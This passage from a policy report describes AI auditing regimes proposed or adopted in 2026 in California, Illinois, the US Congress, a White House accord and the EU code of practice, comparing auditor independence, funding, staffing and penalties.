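One of them, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a voluntary system of independent verification organizations (IVOs). A state agency will decide what an auditor must show to become an IVO, and each applicant proposes its own tests and methods. The company being assessed can pay the IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency can suspend an IVO for a conflict of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity or misleading statements.

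SB 813 gives developers one modest reason to take part. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant but not decisive evidence. This is much weaker than the protection from lawsuits that Ball and Fathom proposed, and a victim can still argue that the audit was poor.

The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know things that officials don't, and rivals may expose each other's self-serving arguments. But the companies all have an interest in standards that are cheap to meet. In the United States, the PCAOB writes auditing standards, subject to approval by the SEC. Congress chose this arrangement after the accounting profession had spent decades writing its own standards.

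The other law, summarized in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), makes registration compulsory from 2029 for auditors who sell audits that a company needs to comply with Californian law. They can't audit a company if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. This rule is broader than the one in Illinois and would be more likely to cover a partnership like Accenture's. They also can't seek a job with a company while taking part in its audit. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case for prosecution. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these requirements because they already have their own regulator.

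According to Mondaq, registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They also may not assess their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the past 12 months. An auditor working under both states' laws could have trouble keeping the required records if an Illinois client forbade it to take any notes away.

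Together, the two states have most of what a basic audit regime would need. Illinois requires audits, and California has a register of auditors and a way to remove bad ones. But California's registration doesn't apply to audits that only Illinois requires, and neither state has an inspectorate that routinely repeats auditors' work.

### Proposals for stricter audits

California may go further. On November 18, 2026, Governor Newsom published recommendations from an expert group that included Gillian Hadfield, who proposed regulatory markets with Jack Clark. Random Lengths News reports that the group wants the state to set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under the recommendations, the state could order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and could limit the use of AI to design its successors.

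These powers would come closer to the FDA's than any in current American AI law, because the state could intervene before a model's release. They have only been recommended, and the legislature would still have to decide who chooses the testers, who pays them and what counts as passing.

The FRONTIER Act is a bill in Congress sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. OpenAI partly supports it. As CBS News describes it, the bill would require auditors to judge whether a developer's promises were good, as well as whether the developer kept them, which is mainly what auditors check under the Illinois law.

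This question is more useful but harder to answer consistently, because AI auditors lack the measured rates of harm that FDA reviewers get from trials. Two competent auditors could disagree, and a developer that chose its own auditor could look for the more lenient one.

### Promises without penalties

The White House Accord of September 2026 describes four layers of control, according to the National Law Review. A company monitors its models during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee then receives both sets of findings and makes sure that managers fix the problems.

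The accord gives AI developers a structure that banks and other large companies already use. It includes almost no detail about the audit itself. It sets no method or auditor qualifications, and companies don't have to publish the results. No agency checks compliance. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so for now they would write the rules for their own auditors. The accord also states that it may later make sense to turn its steps into law.

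The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but following it gives developers an easier way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Gomez and colleagues explain that companies that sign must decide who is responsible for assessing whether their handling of severe risks is adequate, and must report the results to the board or a similar body. They can use their own staff for this assessment. A separate part of the code requires them to have outside evaluators test their riskiest models, but not to commission a full audit, and it allows exceptions, such as when a company can't find a qualified evaluator.

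The table compares the rules and promises already adopted.

| | Binding? | Who appoints the auditor? | Who pays? | Standard | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New York City, Local Law 144** | Yes, on employers | The employer or the software's maker | Whoever appoints | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | Up to $1,500 per violation |
| **EU, Digital Services Act** | Yes, on the largest platforms | The platform | The platform | Duties in the Act; auditors develop many of the details | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
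| **Illinois, SB 315** | Yes, on large frontier developers | The developer | The developer | Duties in the Act and the developer's own plan | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| **California, SB 813 and AB 1405** | Only on auditors | The company, if it wants an audit | The company may pay an IVO | State criteria for IVOs, which propose their own methods | Loss of IVO status or registration |
| **White House Accord** | No | The company | Not specified | Controls work as intended | None |
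| **EU code of practice** | No, though it helps to show compliance with the AI Act | The company, which may use its own staff | The company | The company's handling of severe risks is adequate | None in the code; the AI Act has its own fines |

In every row, the audited company can choose its auditor, as listed companies do. But financial auditing also has detailed common standards and a public inspectorate, and no row has both.

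Auditing frontier AI systems in late 2026 is somewhat like auditing companies just after the US Securities Act of 1933. But accountants then had the advantage of a profession that was already decades old, and they knew what a false balance sheet looked like.

### Who could do the work

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If each of the five to ten American frontier developers had one AAL-2 audit a year at $1 million, the industry would pay $5 million to $10 million a year, about as much as Anthropic alone is likely to spend on federal lobbying in 2026. The cost would grow if companies needed a new audit for each major model or moved to AAL-3, but it would still be small compared with the billion dollars that training a single model can cost.

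Running a register of auditors could cost about as much as the audits themselves. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported that the agency that would run the register estimated its cost at $5 million to $10 million a year. The estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, and the register will cover auditors of many kinds of AI, not only frontier models.

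Evaluators have far less money than the companies they examine. METR, one of the best known, received about $17 million from a group of philanthropists in 2024, its largest publicly announced grant at the time. OpenAI reportedly considered paying about 300 times as much, $5 billion, for Goodfire. Public evaluators can be better funded. The British government gave the predecessor of its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, but the institute chooses its own research and has no duty to audit every developer.

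Skilled staff are scarcer than funding. At the salaries Stein and colleagues used, $1 million would pay for about six AI engineers for a year, before any spending on computers or offices. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will take two person-years and cover just one part of the company's work. An AAL-2 audit would also need people who understand biology, computer security and corporate governance, and few evaluators employ experts in all three.

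Brundage and colleagues think governments would find it especially hard to hire and retain such people and to keep up with new models. They therefore want private auditors to do most of the auditing under public supervision. They also see a political advantage in preventing any single government office from controlling both the rules and the evidence about who broke them. The White House's decision to hold back two companies' models in June 2026 makes this a practical concern. But a small private profession would be hard to punish, as the large accounting firms are.

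Strict independence rules would make the shortage worse. Many people who can test a frontier model have worked for a developer, hope to work for one or do joint research with one. The Malackowskis suggest that Illinois's law would disqualify the specialist evaluators because of such research ties. That probably overstates the law, which forbids a financial interest, not every relationship. Some evaluators may still have to choose between auditing a company and working with it.

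The large accounting firms, by contrast, have thousands of staff, established rules on independence and long experience of checking a company against a written plan, but little experience with frontier models. In one likely arrangement, such a firm would lead an audit and hire specialists for the technical tests, as Brundage and colleagues expect lead auditors to do. The firm would then sign an opinion that depended on tests it could not fully judge, much as financial auditors do when they rely on an outside expert to value a mine or a pension fund.
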